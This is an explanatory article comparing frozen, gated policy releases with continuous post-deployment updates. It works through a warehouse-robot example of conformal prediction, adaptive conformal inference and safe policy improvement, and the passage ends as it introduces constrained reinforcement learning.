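# Frozen, Recalibrated Policy Releases versus Continuous Policy Updates after Deployment

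## What is being compared, and what each guarantee means

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. In most current systems, the rule is a trained model. For example, a warehouse robot's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. Developers usually keep improving a policy after deploying it, mainly in one of two ways. They can freeze the policy between versions, test each new version on fresh runs, and switch to it only if it passes. Or they can let a training program update the policy while it is in use, without testing between updates. A third way is to keep each change small enough that developers can certify the new policy using data from the old one.

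The choice between frozen releases and continuous updates matters most where a bad action can damage goods or injure people, because the two offer different statistical guarantees. Testing a frozen version can give a guarantee about that version, while learning during use generally gives one only about the average over all runs so far, whichever versions produced them.

### Two regimes in one warehouse

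An episode is one run of the policy on a task, from the start to the recorded outcome. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots completes 500 episodes a day, each moving a crate from a shelf to a packing station. Two days after each episode, an inspector reports its cost, which here is a damage score from 0 to 100. An episode is a violation if its cost exceeds the operator's safety limit of 50. At most 1% of episodes may be violations, or five a day.

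Under gated releases, the policy changes only when a new version passes a gate, which consists of a test and recalibration on episodes not used in training. A version is a candidate until engineers approve and freeze it, after which it is a release. In the warehouse, a new candidate arrives each week, and the operator can give it 100 of the 500 daily episodes while a person watches, ready to stop the robot. Under continuous updating, the training program changes the policy as outcomes come in, so there are no candidates.

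| Day | Gated releases | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers deliver a candidate. It runs 100 episodes under supervision; the current release runs 400. | The current version runs all 500 episodes. |
| 3 | The outcomes from day 1 arrive. Engineers store the candidate's 100 for the gate, and neither policy changes. | The outcomes from day 1 arrive, and the training program changes the policy. |
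| 7 | Engineers hold 500 outcomes for the candidate, from days 1 to 5, and can approve or reject it. | The policy has changed every day, each time on outcomes two days old. |
| 8 | The next candidate arrives. The fleet runs whichever release engineers approved last. | The policy changes again. |

In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) proposes a gate for question-answering systems that needs only 50 to 100 human judgments. The system answers each question several times, a person marks the most frequent answer right or wrong, and the result is a single reliability level for that system on that task (94.6% for the language model GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics). A robot fleet needs a broader check. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends validating the policy together with each robot's own camera, tool and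 force sensor. When an update goes wrong, it recommends that the operator restore the last validated configuration and physically test the robot before it returns to work.

An operator can also use both kinds of guarantee on one system. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025), a paper on AI in wireless networks, treats them as phases in the life of an application. Before deployment, the operator limits the probability of missing a performance target under nominal conditions. During deployment, a controller keeps adjusting settings around the model so that average performance over time stays near the target as conditions change. The controller does not change the model itself, so a long-run guarantee does not require retraining.

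### Misses and violations

The safety limit is fixed, but many systems also predict an upper bound for each episode. Before the robot lifts the crate, for example, a program computes a damage score that the episode should not exceed. A miss is an episode whose actual damage score is higher than this bound. Coverage is the share of episodes in which the bound holds, or the probability that it holds. An episode with a bound of 20 and an actual score of 30 is a miss but not a violation, since 30 is below the safety limit of 50. If the bound is 80 and the actual score is 60, the episode is a violation but not a miss.

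Conformal prediction, the family of methods behind most of the guarantees in this field, sets the bound from past errors and so controls how often misses occur. An engineer who sees too many misses can raise the bound, but reducing violations requires the robot to act differently. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that a prediction set can grow until it includes the outcome, whereas the environment determines which actions are acceptable.

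The two are linked in one case, when the bound is never higher than the limit. Any cost above the limit is then also above the bound, so every violation is a miss. If the limit is 50, a bound of 50 or less that holds for 99% of episodes therefore keeps violations to at most 1%, but a bound of 80 that holds just as often doesn't guarantee this.

### Why a calibration belongs to one policy

Calibration uses episodes that engineers keep out of training, called the calibration set, to set a bound or test a limit. Applying the result to the next episode relies on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution, which means the order of the episodes carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do draws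 without replacement from a fixed pool. If 99 calibration costs and one new cost are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new cost is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Engineers therefore know, without knowing the distribution of costs, that it has a 10% chance of being among the ten highest.

Even with one frozen candidate, the assumption may not hold. The order of the episodes matters if supervisors give the candidate only the wide aisles during the test, or if heavier stock arrives a month later. The second case is an example of drift, a change in the policy's environment over time.

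A change of policy breaks exchangeability between old and new episodes even if the warehouse stays exactly as it was. Let x be the starting situation (the crate, the shelf, the aisle), a the action and c the cost. Following *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022), the joint distribution of situation and cost under a policy π is

P_π(x, c) = P(x) ∫ P(c | x, a) π(a | x) da.

The warehouse determines P(x), the mix of jobs, and P(c | x, a), the damage that a given action does in a given situation. Only the policy π differs between versions, and that is enough to change how damage depends on the situation. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the point to episodes of many actions, where changing the policy changes the distribution of paths but not of starting states.

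As a hypothetical example, suppose the cost exceeds the bound in 20% of episodes where the robot corners fast and in 1% of the others. A release that corners fast in 10% of episodes has a miss rate of 2.9%. If its successor corners fast in 60% of episodes, the miss rate rises to 12.4%, even though the warehouse and the bound are the same.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured an effect of this kind on recordings from a physical robot arm. They used a fixed model that predicts the next camera view from recent frames and an action. From a pool of 192 single-step transitions, they drew a calibration sample that favoured small movements and a test sample that favoured large ones. Prediction sets with a 90% target covered 90.2% of outcomes when the two samples had the same mix, and 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0% as the difference between the mixes grew, although the predictor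 and the physics stayed the same. The shift was artificial and the predictions reached only one step ahead, so the 55% figure does not predict coverage after a real software update. Reweighting the calibration data by the known ratio between the two mixes brought coverage back to 91.0%. Certifying small updates from old data relies on the same basic idea.

The same problem can arise between a policy and its own training examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested a failure detector that had to be calibrated on examples of normal behaviour. Calibrating it on fifty successful runs of the policy in each simulated task domain worked well. Using the demonstrations that had trained the policy avoided the need to collect those runs, but it significantly raised the false alarm rate.

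With gated releases, the episodes of each version can at least be exchangeable among themselves. When continuous updating changes the policy every day, each change splits the record again, and each new version also depends on how earlier episodes turned out. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, call this feedback covariate shift, because the policy affects the data used to produce the next policy. The episodes then differ in distribution and also depend on one another. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution that has a density. But the general method requires knowing that density, and its running time grows with the factorial of the number of data points.

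### Three guarantees

Write C for the cost of a new episode, U for its predicted bound, D for a calibration set of n episodes, and α for the tolerated miss rate. Marginal coverage is the basic per-release guarantee:

P(C ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability in this formula is an average over both the new episode and the calibration set, as Colombo (2026) explains in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If a great many identical warehouses each drew their own calibration set and then ran one more episode, the bound would hold in at least 90% of them with α = 0.1. A real operator has one warehouse and one calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that an unusual batch of data, though rare, could lead to misses on nearly all future cases without contradicting the guarantee. Smaller shortfalls are common. Their formula for the spread of coverage implies that,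 with 100 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, about 45% of calibration sets produce a bound whose true coverage is below 90%. The standard deviation of coverage is about three percentage points, so most of these shortfalls are small.

An operator who wants assurance about the calibration set actually drawn needs a statement with two layers:

P_D( P(C ≤ U | D) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage the frozen release will have, given this calibration set. The outer probability is over the random draw of that set, and δ is the accepted chance of drawing one that leaves coverage below the target. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee training-conditional coverage, as in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022). It requires a somewhat higher bound and a stronger assumption, that the episodes are independent draws from one distribution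 and not merely exchangeable. If the operator doesn't raise the bound, a slightly weaker guarantee still holds. For any margin γ, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²). For the 500 candidate episodes whose outcomes arrive within a week, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that means coverage of at least 85% with a probability of about 92%.

Neither per-release guarantee controls which episodes the misses fall on. If one crate in seven holds glass, overall coverage of 90% is compatible with 95% for ordinary crates and 60% for glass. Engineers can fix this for a few groups named in advance by calibrating on each group separately, provided each has enough episodes, but they cannot do so for every possible starting situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when situations vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage in each of them under any distribution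 would be useless. On the warehouse's damage score, it would have to set the bound at the maximum of 100 at least 90% of the time. One of Colombo's bounds gives a weaker result, that a marginal guarantee of 90% implies coverage of at least 50% in at least 80% of situations, averaging over calibration sets. Both per-release guarantees also stop holding under drift, and neither carries over to the next version.

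Long-run coverage is a different sort of claim. Let m_t be 1 if episode t is a miss and 0 otherwise. Then

(1/T) Σ m_t → α as T grows, with the sum running over episodes 1 to T.

This formula involves no probability and requires no assumption about where the episodes come from. A simple rule can meet the guarantee by raising the bound after each miss and lowering it slightly after each success. This works for any sequence of bounded scores, regardless of policy changes or drift, which makes the long-run guarantee attractive for a continuously updated policy. With a constant step size, the guaranteed limit on the gap between the average and α shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

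A guarantee on average coverage doesn't limit when the misses happen. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with a constant step size, even on independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the true coverage never stops swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, although the average meets the guarantee. An operator therefore can't use the average to judge whether the bound on the next crate is reliable.

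All three forms can also be stated for violations. Let r be the violation probability of the version in use. The marginal form requires the average of r, over the data that engineers used to choose the version, to be at most 0.01. The stricter form requires P(r > 0.01) ≤ δ. Guo and colleagues state both forms for losses such as breaching a constraint. The long-run form, which Simeone and colleagues state for performance targets in general, requires the share of violations up to episode T to be at most 0.01 plus a term that tends to zero as T grows. To meet any of these requirements, the operator needs a setting that makes the robots more cautious and actually reduces damage, since moving the predicted bound up or down does not help.

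The warehouse's rule of "at most 1%" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether it applies to each release or to the long-run average. If it applies to each release, a version with a true violation rate of 2% breaks the rule from its first day. If it applies to the long-run average, the fleet could run at 2% for a month, with about 300 violations in 15,000 episodes, provided later months bring the average back down.

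## The case for frozen releases

One argument for freezing a policy is that test results, safety reviews and approvals apply only to the version that was evaluated. A changed policy may well be better, but nobody has evidence of that until someone tests it. On this view, a policy that changes every day never has a certificate that applies to the version in use.

### What has to stay fixed

Some researchers who want deployed models to keep learning accept this argument. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, write that the limiting factor for learning in deployment is "not GPU time; it is loss of certification". They are writing about language models, which after release accumulate a benchmark report, integration tests, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and increasingly an outside approval. All of these apply to one exact file. An ordinary update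 produces a different file, so the developer has to rebuild the evidence.

Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the released file recoverable. A compressed model stores each weight as one of a few permitted values, so an interval of nearby weights rounds to the same stored value. The method writes new knowledge only inside these intervals. Rounding the updated weights then gives back the released file, and the operator can withdraw the update by subtracting it. But the updated model still behaves differently, and they don't claim that the release's validation transfers to it. In one sequence of six updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first update, while the original file was still recoverable. The method is useful because it makes it easy to go back to the certified model, but the updated model still needs its own test.

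Work on robots reaches the same conclusion. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that the safety evidence for an old policy may not apply to a new one, even if the new policy inherits the old one's skills. It therefore treats release as a separate authorisation that covers stated conditions and safeguards. *Physical AI* ties each safety claim to a specific policy, robot body and set of operating conditions, and warns that better task performance alone does not establish safety.

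Freezing a release means freezing more than the network's weights. Many robot policies output normalised numbers, which a separate setting converts into physical movements. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) argues that changing this setting creates a different policy, even if the weights and the network's outputs stay the same. In the warehouse, a wrong conversion factor could make an arm swing twice as far as it did in the test. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends assessing the policy together with its observation processing, action interface, monitor and backup controller. A release in this sense is the whole combination, and changing any part of it calls for at least some new testing.

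Aviation has also started with frozen models. According to The Air Current, the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a planned standard for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that its framework deliberately starts with limits, including "preventing adaptive or continuous learning". EASA (2026) has since extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the results of its own actions. This does not itself permit learning in flight, since developers can train a policy this way and then freeze it. The aviation rules show what regulators currently know how to assess, but they are weaker evidence that frozen systems cause fewer accidents.

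### The gate, step by step

In the warehouse, the gate for a weekly candidate could work as follows.

1. Engineers train the candidate on past episodes. They also train a predictor, which estimates the damage ĉ(x) to expect from a starting situation x.
2. They freeze the candidate, the predictor and every setting that affects the robot's movements.
3. The frozen candidate runs 100 supervised episodes a day for five days. These 500 episodes form the calibration set.
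4. For each episode, engineers compute a score s = c − ĉ(x), the amount by which the actual damage c exceeded the prediction.
5. They sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451. Call this score q. The bound for a new episode is U = ĉ(x) + q.
6. They compare the candidate with the safety limit. To do so, they apply the same rule to the raw damage scores with α = 0.01, which makes k equal to 496, and require the 496th smallest to be at most 50. In other words, at most four of the 500 episodes may be violations.
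7. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new release and runs unchanged. If it fails, the current release stays in service.
8. Engineers monitor the release. If it does worse than the calibration implied, they fall back to an earlier release or restrict what the robots may do.

Steps 2 to 5 are split conformal prediction, the simplest conformal method. "Split" means that the training and calibration data are separate.

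If the supervisor stops the robot just before it drops a crate, the recorded damage is lower than it would have been without supervision. Engineers can account for this by giving every stopped episode the maximum damage score of 100. This may overstate the candidate's damage, but it can only raise the bound, so the bound remains valid.

The comparison in step 6 guarantees only that the probability of a candidate passing and then committing a violation in its next episode is at most 1%. The violation rate among candidates that pass can be higher. A candidate with a true rate of 2% has about a 3% chance of passing, so if engineers deliver many such candidates, one will eventually pass. An operator who wants a firm claim about a particular candidate must tolerate fewer than four violations or collect more episodes.

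Monitoring in step 8 also relies on the calibration. At 500 episodes a day and α = 0.1, the operator should expect about 50 misses a day. Eighty misses in a day would be a strong sign that something has changed. Continuous updating has no such fixed reference, because a change in the miss rate could come from the warehouse or the latest update.

### Why the bound holds, and where freezing comes in

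The proof needs only the rank of the next score. Suppose that the n calibration scores and the score of the next episode are exchangeable, with no ties. Sort all n+1 of them together. The next score is at or below q exactly when its rank is k or lower. Because the scores are exchangeable, each of the n+1 ranks is equally likely, so

P(s_{n+1} ≤ q) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

For the warehouse, this probability is 451/501, or 90.02%. Adding ĉ(x) to both sides of s_{n+1} ≤ q gives the coverage statement C ≤ U. Ties can only raise the probability. If the calibration set is so small that k exceeds n, no score is high enough to serve as q, and engineers have to set the bound at the maximum damage of 100.

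The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor leads to large scores and a high bound, but the bound still holds with the stated probability. The same argument applies to each later episode of the release, as long as the episode is exchangeable with the calibration set.

The proof relies on freezing to make exchangeability plausible. The policy and the predictor must be final before calibration begins. If engineers trained the predictor on the calibration episodes, it would fit those episodes better than new ones, so the calibration scores would tend to be too small and the bound too low. The policy must also stay the same after calibration, because an update after episode 500 would break the exchangeability between the calibration scores and the score of episode 501.

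In Mittal and Gupta's robot-arm recordings, coverage fell to 55% when only the mix of movements changed, which shows why the policy must not change after calibration. Their model predicted large movements less accurately (the correlation between movement size and error was 0.80), so a bound calibrated mostly on small movements was too low for large ones. Reweighting worked almost as well when the ratio between the two mixes had to be estimated from data as when it was known. But it reduced precision, since 500 reweighted calibration points carried about as much information as 73 ordinary ones.

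In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) applied the frozen procedure to a simulated tutor that decides how much help each student gets. They froze the trained model and the tutoring policy, then predicted the difference in final outcomes between two groups of students. They calibrated on 100 simulated cohorts with α = 0.05, so the bound on the prediction error was the 96th smallest error. The actual difference fell inside the predicted interval in 98 of 100 new cohorts. They conclude from the proof that after any update, engineers must freeze the new policy and calibrate it again on new cohorts, because scores from different policies can't be mixed.

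The same test also shows that calibrated intervals can be too wide to be of much use. The intervals were about 0.94 wide, which is large compared with the differences they were meant to predict, so they hardly helped to tell whether a difference was close to zero. Similarly, a warehouse bound of 95 on every crate would almost always hold, but the operator would learn very little from it.

### Do updates improve a deployed policy?

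A gate would add little if updates reliably made policies better. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this for self-driving cars. They used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which choose a car's path from the positions of surrounding objects. They trained each planner further on seven groups of traffic scenes from recorded human driving, one group at a time. The core suite had 24 runs, one for each combination of two planners, four update methods and three versions of the training sequence (two random seeds in one order, and one run in reverse order).

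The authors compared the final version from each run with the deployed planner it started from, using two closed-loop scores. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions, and those decisions affect the situations the car faces next. With two kinds of simulated traffic, this made 96 comparisons. None of the confidence intervals lay entirely above zero, so no run measurably improved on the deployed planner.

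Many update runs made the planner worse. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, in one kind of traffic, the updated planner failed a scenario that the deployed one had passed in 146 cases, and passed one that the deployed planner had failed in 56. Diffusion Planner did better when the update method replayed some earlier scenes during training, showing no detectable change in any of the three runs. On a larger panel of 630 scenarios, however, all eight final versions tested scored below their starting planner, including Diffusion Planner with replay.

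Open-loop evaluation alone would have missed much of the damage. It compares the planner's proposed path with the path that the human driver took, without simulating what happens next. Six of the 12 PlanTF runs ended with a planner that had lower average open-loop error than the deployed one, but all 12 ended with a planner that was worse on every closed-loop score. Li and colleagues also simulated release gates that used only open-loop error. Two of those gates approved seven different runs between them, and all seven scored below the deployed planner in closed loop, three of them by a detectable margin. This is a good reason for the third step of the gate, in which the candidate has to act in new episodes, since recordings of someone else's driving don't show the consequences of the candidate's mistakes.

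An update on one scene group, labelled "stationary", badly damaged Diffusion Planner when it trained only small added modules and replayed no earlier scenes. The planner's main closed-loop score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 when this update came last. When it came earlier, the next update largely repaired the damage. An operator who looked only at the final version might then never notice, but under continuous updating, a fleet would have driven with the damaged planner until the repair. A closed-loop gate would very likely have kept that version off the road.

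These results have limits. The main panel had only 64 scenarios, too few to detect small gains. The sequence of updates was artificial, and the PlanTF starting point was a planner the authors had trained themselves, not one from a commercial fleet. In a separate set of runs with another update method, several final versions scored slightly above the deployed planner, but the differences were too small for the panel to confirm. The planners learned from recorded human driving, whereas a continuously updated policy might learn from its own outcomes. The study shows that an operator can't assume an update is an improvement, even when training error falls, but it doesn't show that updating fails in general.

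### An older idea

The gate predates its conformal version. In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published high-confidence policy improvement, a method that limits the probability of accepting a policy whose average performance is below a chosen threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes such a procedure. The algorithm divides recorded episodes into two parts. It uses the first to search for a candidate policy that is predicted to pass a safety test, and the second to run that test once. If the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

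The restriction to a single test matters because a bad candidate may pass by luck if engineers try many on the same test data. Later versions allow several candidates but correct for the number of attempts. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) controls the expected share of false approvals among the candidates that pass, while *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides the permitted error probability among the candidates. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a car keeps its current driving policy until the lower bound on a candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

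In 2019 Thomas and other colleagues generalised the approach under the name Seldonian algorithms. The user defines undesirable behaviour and sets a limit on the probability that the algorithm returns a solution that behaves that way. The algorithm must keep the probability below that limit, and it may return no solution.

High-confidence policy improvement differs from the warehouse gate in two ways. First, it usually evaluates a candidate using episodes that other policies produced, reweighted to reflect the candidate's choices. This makes it also a forerunner of certifying small updates from old data. Second, it bounds average performance, whereas the conformal bound applies to the loss in the next episode. A policy with an excellent average can still occasionally drop a crate of glass, so a fleet operator may want both bounds.

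### Does a frozen policy go stale?

The obvious objection to frozen releases is that conditions drift after deployment. A certificate issued in March may no longer describe the warehouse accurately by May. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a deployment claim can lapse without any obvious failure, for instance when the tools, payloads or workspace change.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested whether a certified release stays safe when the rules change, using software agents that repeatedly improve a program. In 20 of 72 runs, the most recent version certified under the old rules was unsafe under the new ones, so falling back to it would have been a mistake in those runs. The original program, which the agents had never updated, was safe and fully correct in all 72, but the oldest version may not do as well elsewhere.

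Defenders of frozen releases reply that a policy frozen between releases can still change at each new release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a cycle in which operators validate, deploy, monitor and diagnose a system, then restrict or update it and validate it again. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The experiment with changed rules supports this reply. When the procedure retested programs under the new rules before deploying them, 22 of the 72 runs went from unsafe to safe and none went from safe to unsafe. However, the retest could catch only problems that its test suite covered.

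Some changes need only a local repair. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers a controller with a mathematical proof that it stays out of certain unsafe regions. If a new unsafe region appears after deployment, the controller may enter it because nobody trained it to avoid that region, and the old proof may not cover it. The paper proposes repairing the system once, preserving the original policy and proof where possible, and then reusing the repaired system. In the warehouse, a new pillar in one aisle might call for this kind of repair, without retraining the robots for the other aisles.

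Gradual change is harder to handle, because a candidate that passes on last week's episodes may be out of date by the time it enters service. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) adapts the gate to this case. The operator replaces the current safe policy only if the test shows, with high confidence, that the candidate will outperform it in the future. Otherwise, the current policy stays in service and collects data for the next attempt. This method helps only when past episodes allow a reasonable forecast. A sudden change, such as a new supplier's fragile packaging, gives no trend to extrapolate.

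A frozen policy still can't correct itself between the change and the next release, so the operator has to rely on restrictions during that time. If heavier crates cause the extra misses, for example, the robots can keep moving light crates while people handle the heavy ones, until a new candidate passes the gate with heavy crates in its calibration set.

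## The case for continuous updating

The wait for the next release can be long. Suppose heavier stock arrives in the warehouse on day 2, just after a candidate trained without heavy crates has entered the gate. The next candidate arrives on day 8, and engineers can't approve it before day 14. Under continuous updating, the training program receives the first outcomes with heavy crates on day 4 and starts adjusting the policy that day.

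Drift also makes the calibration set out of date. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) therefore proposes correcting the bound after every outcome. The main theoretical argument for continuous updating is that this method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps the long-run miss rate close to a target without any assumption about how the data or the policy change.

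### A bound that corrects itself

Adaptive conformal inference uses the same predictor and scores as the gate. It keeps α as the target miss rate, but computes the bound for episode t from a working miss rate α_t. It adds to the predicted damage the score that a share 1 − α_t of recent scores do not exceed. Once the outcome is known, it changes the working rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − m_t).

Here γ is the step size, and m_t is again 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1%, a miss lowers α_t by 0.99γ, which raises the next bound. An episode without a miss raises α_t by 0.01γ, which lowers the next bound slightly. It takes 99 such episodes to offset one miss, so α_t stays level only if about 1% of episodes are misses.

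The working rate α_t can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If it falls below 0, the method sets the bound to the maximum damage score of 100, which makes a miss impossible. If it rises above 1, the method sets the bound below zero, which makes a miss certain.

These two rules keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves α_t by less than γ, so an update that takes it below 0 can't take it below −γ. Once α_t is below 0, the next episode can't be a miss, so the next update must raise it. The same reasoning applies at the upper limit.

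The rest of the proof is addition. Summing the updates from episode 1 to episode T cancels all the intermediate values of α_t and leaves

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ Σ (α − m_t).

Rearranging gives the gap between the actual miss rate and the target:

(1/T) Σ m_t − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the size of this gap is at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

The proof uses only the record of misses and the two rules for extreme values of α_t, so the bound on the gap still holds if engineers retrain the policy, the predictor or both after every episode. It would hold even if someone deliberately chose crates to cause misses. However, the guarantee limits only misses. If an update makes the robots break more crates, the method raises the predicted damage until misses are rare enough again, but it doesn't reduce the breakage.

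Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. They compared it with a version that kept α_t fixed. Both versions refitted the forecasting model each day to the most recent 1,250 trading days, so only the feedback from misses differed. The fixed version's coverage over two-year periods strayed far from 90% on four stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if misses had occurred independently at random 10% of the time. The paper features those four stocks because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all 12. This suggests that retraining a deployed system on recent data doesn't by itself keep its bounds calibrated.

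### What the guarantee means for the fleet

Suppose the warehouse sets a target miss rate of 1%, starts with α_1 = 0.01 and uses γ = 0.005, the step size from the stock experiments. The gap is then at most (0.99 + 0.005)/(0.005T), or 199/T. This guarantees a gap of no more than one percentage point only after about 19,900 episodes, or 40 days at 500 episodes a day. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the bound less stable.

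| Step size γ | Largest possible gap | Episodes until the gap is at most one point | Days | Effect of one miss when α_t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199/T | 19,900 | 40 | α_t falls to about 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 20.8/T | 2,080 | 4.2 | The bound stays at 100 for about 80 episodes |
| 0.5 | 2.98/T | 298 | 0.6 | The bound stays at 100 for nearly 100 episodes |

With the two larger step sizes, the method can meet its target by giving the operator a useless bound most of the time. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and recommend larger steps where the environment changes more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that holding long-run average coverage very close to its target makes coverage fluctuate from moment to moment, even on stable data.

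The 40-day figure is too pessimistic about the error that matters most to the operator. It covers gaps in both directions, and nearly all of the 199 comes from the possibility of too few misses. To limit an excess of misses, the operator needs only the lower limit on α_t. The number of misses can then exceed 1% of the episodes by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is three. After 300 episodes, the miss rate can therefore be at most one percentage point above the target. (It can never be more than one point below a target of 1%.)

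But all these figures assume that each outcome arrives before the next episode starts. In the warehouse, inspectors report damage two days later, so about 1,000 episodes run before the method can respond to a change. If all of them were misses, the excess could approach 1,000 instead of three, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would take about 200 days. Faster inspection would therefore improve the guarantee more than a better choice of γ. In a more realistic case, if new packaging raised the miss rate from 1% to 5%, the operator should expect about 50 misses in those two days instead of 10.

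### Steering the robots as well as the bound

To reduce violations, the feedback has to change what the robot does. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same algebra to a setting λ that controls how boldly a system acts. In the warehouse, λ could be the robots' speed, where 1 means full speed and 0 or less means that the robot leaves the crate for a person. The update after each episode is

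λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, ε is the tolerated violation rate and η is the step size. A violation slows the robots down, and each episode without one lets them go slightly faster. Summing the updates as before gives

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{T+1}) / (ηT).

The violation rate therefore approaches ε or stays below it, as long as λ has a lower limit. With predicted bounds, λ always has one, because a bound of 100 can't be wrong, but with actions it may not. If the robots break crates even at their lowest speed, λ keeps falling and the violations continue.

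For this reason, the method needs an assumption that Lekeufack and colleagues call eventual safety. There must be a cautious setting λ_safe and a number K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K episodes in a row, the average loss over those episodes is at most ε, whatever crates arrive. The violation rate after T episodes is then at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / T,

provided λ doesn't start far below λ_safe. If K is 1, the most cautious setting must avoid violations altogether. Leaving the crate for a person meets this condition if the operator counts only damage by robots. If K is 500 and ε is 1%, the cautious setting may commit up to five violations in 500 episodes, but the guarantee becomes weaker by 500/T.

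Suppose the fleet starts at half speed, with λ_1 = 0.5, η = 0.05, λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. If outcomes were immediate, the violation rate could exceed 1% by at most 11/T after T episodes, which is one percentage point after 1,100 episodes. This limit would hold no matter how often the training program changed the policy, as long as a robot with λ at 0 still left the crate alone.

The plain update can respond too slowly after a long run without violations. Over 10,000 such episodes, λ would rise from 0.5 to 5.5, although anything above 1 just means full speed. It would then take about 90 violations in quick succession before the robots slowed down at all. If the operator caps λ at 1, the first violation slows them immediately. The upper limit on violations still holds with the cap, because the cap can only make λ smaller. The limit also now applies to any stretch of n episodes, which can contain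 at most 0.01n + 21 violations. In a month of 15,000 episodes, that would be 171, compared with the 300 that a purely long-run rule could allow.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a busy walkway, using pedestrian movements recorded in one video. The method adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With large enough step sizes, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A robot using adaptive conformal inference to draw safety zones around people took 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at every step size tested. The zones grew after any wrong prediction, even about pedestrians far from the robot's path, and sometimes left the robot stuck in the crowd. The new method also led to a collision at the smallest step size tested, although the robot's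 average distance from people was 3.3 metres.

In a second simulation, the method adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt to keep a robot's rate of failed grasps at or below 5%. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the failure rate never exceeded that target, and the robot picked up about as many items as it would have at the best fixed speed for the target. However, the method doesn't guarantee productivity, so a fleet could satisfy the safety guarantee by leaving every crate for people.

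The same feedback can decide when a backup policy should take over. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use a learned model to estimate how safe each proposed action is. After the action, their method compares that estimate with a new one based on what the system observes next. If the first estimates have been too optimistic, the method requires a larger safety margin and switches to the backup sooner. In simulated driving and navigation tasks, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. Huriot et al. call the method's guarantee "soft" because it limits how often the safety estimates are wrong by more than the margin, but doesn't directly limit collisions. Nobody has certified that the backup policy is safe.

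### Learning under a long-run constraint

A conformal controller adjusts one setting outside a policy. Reinforcement learning researchers have also studied how the policy itself can learn while staying within a limit. They usually model this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which a system moves through states, receives rewards for its actions and must keep its expected cost below a limit.

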